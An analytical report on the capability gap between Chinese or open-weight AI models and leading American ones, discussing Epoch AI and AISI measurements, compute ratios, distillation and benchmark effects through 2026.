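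## Developers with less compute: how far behind they stay

Chinese developers and most makers of open-weight models have trained with far less compute than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each new model they release lets researchers measure again how far behind they are. Researchers usually report the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the leading models were at the level of the follower's best current model.

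Epoch AI measured China's lag behind the United States on the ECI from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and counted back to the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. Every frontier model in that period was American.

The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. That peak partly reflects a pause at the frontier, because under this method the lag grew by a day for every day that GPT-4 held the record and no Chinese model matched it. In November 2023, the Chinese model Yi-34B was about 9 points behind GPT-4, and the lag was eight months. The lag then grew by another six months, although the record barely moved before the spring.

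Epoch AI also found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. In 2026 the average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The open-weight lag overlaps with the Chinese one, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. It looks shorter partly because one of the best open models in 2024 was Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, which had plenty of chips. The 2026 estimate also uses a lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier record-holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled datasets. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. Epoch AI thinks even these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers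 don't always release their best models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag on hacking tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that models must attack from start to finish. One network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

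AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says the results are not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Estimates from later in 2026 vary with the test. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a Substack post by scaling01 (2026), used early benchmark results to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5, which put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It was only about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks. It also took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.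 But when AISI and its American counterpart tested its hacking skills, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

By late 2026 the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reports a forecast that the lag could reach nine months.

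### From months to points

A constant lag in months can be a growing gap in capability, because the gap in points also depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

gap in points = lag in months × frontier points per year / 12

Before April 2024, the frontier advanced about 8 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of about 5 points. Since then it has advanced about 15 points a year, so the same lag means a gap of about 9. The effect on time horizons is larger. With METR's doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, a model seven months ahead has a horizon about twice as long. With the 89-day doubling time since 2024, its horizon is about five times as long.

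The table shows the gap in points at six dates. The January 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the other scores come from the edition of the data that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-4, 126.0 | Qwen-14B, 112.4 | 13.6 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, 126.0 | Yi-34B, 117.4 | 8.6 |
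| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | about 10 |

The score for GPT-6 Astra is from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The last gap is the least reliable because scaling01's figure for Kimi K3 is unofficial and uses an earlier edition of the index. Claude Fable 5 gained about 2 points between editions, so part of the 10-point gap may come from the change of scale.

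The gap shrank until DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and has grown since. Six dates are too few to establish a trend, and single releases move the gap by several points. But the dates show that a lag of "about half a year" has corresponded to gaps of very different sizes.

A backward-looking lag is also a poor guide to how long the follower will need to catch up. scaling01 estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, has an ECI of about 161. If the overall Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), the developer of GLM, give about 9 months.

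### How much compute the followers have

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

Countries are harder to compare than companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States, about seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes chips that China makes itself. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold.

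China's total compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates that nearly agree. Counting chips gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do gives 2.8 million. The second estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 and assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any time. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

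Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and ServerNews reports that IFP expects these rentals to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Export limits therefore constrain Chinese developers less than chip sales figures suggest.

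A data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Colossus 2 will also grow, and that chips, not electricity, limit the Chinese site.

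A developer's total supply of compute, which it has to divide between experiments, training and customers, seems more likely to have kept Chinese training runs small than the size of the largest site, Horinger. Horinger's first building has had about 19,000 H100-equivalents since June 2025. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, six times Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In practice, Huawei may need the chips for other work, and a training run may use them less efficiently.

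The ratio is also likely to change. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also estimates that by then Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory for its chips and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined ratio of about 100.

### Does the gap match the slope?

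The average slope within model families predicts a gap of about 9 ECI points for a tenfold difference in compute. The observed gap was about 8 points in early 2026, and seven months of progress at the recent pace is about 9 points. These similar figures don't establish that compute accounts for the whole gap.

The match depends on which compute ratio and slope one chooses. The next table shows the predicted gap in points for several combinations, using the slope for LLaMA 3.1, the average slope within families, and the slope for all models with compute estimates.

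| Compute ratio and where it comes from | Slope of 6 | Slope of 9 | Slope of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (national shares of AI compute) | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 (Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu together) | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 16 (IFP's estimate for training compute) | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 35 (OpenAI's research compute against MiniMax's) | 9 | 14 | 19 |

Predictions range from 5 to 19 points, so at least one would have matched almost any gap that Epoch AI could have found. The tenfold figure also understates the compute gap between individual companies, because it adds two Chinese companies together. Zhipu alone has well under a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget.

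Spending also differs from training compute. OpenAI's 35-fold lead over MiniMax in spending shrinks to about 15-fold when only final training runs are counted. Any compute ratio for the leading closed models of 2026 is a guess. They used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 if they matched GPT-5, and 86 times as much if they matched Grok 4. At 86 times, the slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute predicts a gap of 17 points.

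In two more pairs of models, the follower also did better on the ECI than the slope predicts, as in most of the earlier comparisons. GPT-4 took about 34 times as much training compute as Yi-34B and was 8.6 points ahead in November 2023, or 5.6 points per tenfold difference in compute. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1, it took about ten times as much as DeepSeek-R1, and it was 3 points ahead.

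Epoch AI finds that the difference in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. It also guesses, with low confidence, that the ratio of total compute has hardly changed, and suggests that this is why the capability gap hasn't changed much. But it has too little data on total budgets to check the ratio independently, so neither the steady lag nor the steady ratio can yet confirm the other.

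The slope within families leaves out differences in methods and staff, which can shorten or lengthen the lag. A gap of 9 points could result from a larger compute effect partly offset by a good deal of help from the leaders' models.

### Learning from the leaders' models

A developer with less compute can distil a rival's model, at least loosely, by training on the text of its answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation is especially useful now that American developers spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, because the answers contain skills that took a lot of compute to produce.

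Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to do this, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Claude. A threefold to fivefold saving corresponds to about 4 to 6 ECI points at the average slope, or three to five months at the recent pace.

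The IFP study gives distillation a larger role. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the study calculated that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and attributed the difference from the observed 6.5 months to distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives nearly the same figures, but attributes the difference to everything a follower gains by staying close behind, including proven methods and cheaper copies of training environments. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream.

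The 13-month figure assumes that scores rise steeply with compute. At 15 points a year, 13 months equals about 16 points, or 13.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. With the average slope within model families, a 16-fold compute ratio predicts a gap of 11 points, or less than nine months. Distillation would then have shortened the lag by only about two months. Estimates of how much Chinese developers rely on American models therefore depend on the same uncertain slope as estimates of the effect of compute.

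New defences against distillation may show how much it helps developers with less compute keep up. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although Anthropic doesn't expect them to work forever. If distillation shortens the lag by half a year, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same period, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

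### Methods, talent and experiments

Followers can also copy methods without using the leaders' models. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details.

A developer that only copies the leader's methods would lag even with the same compute, because copying takes time. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. At 15 points a year, the frontier gains nearly 4 points in that time, so the follower would be several points behind. This delay probably explains some of the observed lag.

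Less compute also means fewer experiments, which can leave a follower with worse methods as well as smaller models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed the cost of experiments. Some methods, such as the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), also help more at larger scale. Leading companies can now run more copies of better models to speed up their own research, and Epoch AI expects this to matter more over the next few years. These effects should make the lag longer than the slope within model families predicts. The observed gap isn't clearly larger than that, so either the effects have been small or imitation has offset them.

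Differences in talent could widen or narrow the gap. By one count of papers at a major conference, cited by Hindustan Times, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that more and more of them are staying in China to work. But Epoch AI thinks the American companies probably employ the strongest researchers, and estimates that they pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Nobody seems to have estimated how much talent affects the gap in ECI points.

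### Training for benchmarks and timing releases

Followers look closer to the leaders on benchmarks if they train specifically for public tests. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills and none was a serious mathematics benchmark. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Training for the tests would likely produce this pattern, but so might a company's decision to prioritize coding over mathematics.

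Whether Chinese models appear to be behind depends partly on the measure used. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as equal to the G7 and its partners in AI models, although it rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors. A judgement about competitiveness can reasonably include price, which the ECI leaves out, and Chinese models are cheap. In AISI's cyber tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By contrast, Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind while commentators kept describing them as catching up.

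Using release dates also distorts the lag. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The American lead would be longer if it were measured from when developers have a model instead of when they release it. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could hide about another month of the lead. If American developers hold back their best models for longer, the measured lag will shrink even without additional progress by Chinese developers. Followers would also get their training data later, which should slow them down after a delay.

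### The case that compute limits hold the gap open

Chinese developers' lag behind American ones never fell below four months in the three years that Epoch AI measured. Over that time Chinese developers distilled American models, read the published research, smuggled or rented American chips and released several unusually efficient models, but none of this produced a model at the frontier. The gap in points is roughly what a tenfold compute disadvantage would predict, and it has widened since early 2025, while American companies were building much larger data centers. On this view, efficiency improvements keep followers close to the leaders, but only more compute would let them catch up.

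To show that a shortage of compute causes the lag, one would have to show that the gap changes with the compute ratio. Developers with a fifth of the leader's compute should be closer than developers with a twentieth, and a developer that gained access to many more chips should catch up. Meta doesn't fit this pattern well. Its compute at the end of 2025 predicts a gap to OpenAI of about 2 points, but the actual gap was 22, and it arose without any shortage of chips. One would also have to subtract the part of the lag that comes from copying, because a follower with plenty of compute would have that lag too.

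A steady lag also doesn't prove that compute has as large an effect as people often assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. At the average slope, a tenfold advantage corresponds to 9 ECI points, which would take one to two years if the frontier gained 4.5 to 9 points a year, as it did before April 2024. At the current pace, 9 points take about seven months.

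### The case that followers catch up cheaply

In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, 15 points more than DeepSeek-V3 had scored thirteen months earlier, with about 1.7 times the estimated training compute. At the average slope, the additional compute accounts for about 2 of the 15 points. Kimi K2.5 was also within 2 points of GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute.

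MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of the Artificial Analysis index falls about 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. At that rate, the compute needed falls 11-fold in seven months, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model after about seven months, which is the average lag that Epoch AI found. With the 6-fold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take 15 months.

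The 60-fold figure describes how much less compute it takes each year to reach a level that someone else has already reached, with help from distillation and training for benchmarks. It probably overstates how much methods have improved. Someone replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong calls it an overestimate but also considers the common figure of 3-fold a year too low.

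This case would undermine the argument for compute limits only if followers stayed close even when they couldn't learn from the leaders' outputs, and on private tests they couldn't have trained for. They would also have to overtake a leader at some point, or at least close the last few months of the lag. A follower can reach each level with little compute and still stay behind indefinitely, because the leader has already passed that level. A limit on compute could then keep a country about half a year behind, while delaying its access to any given capability by only that long.
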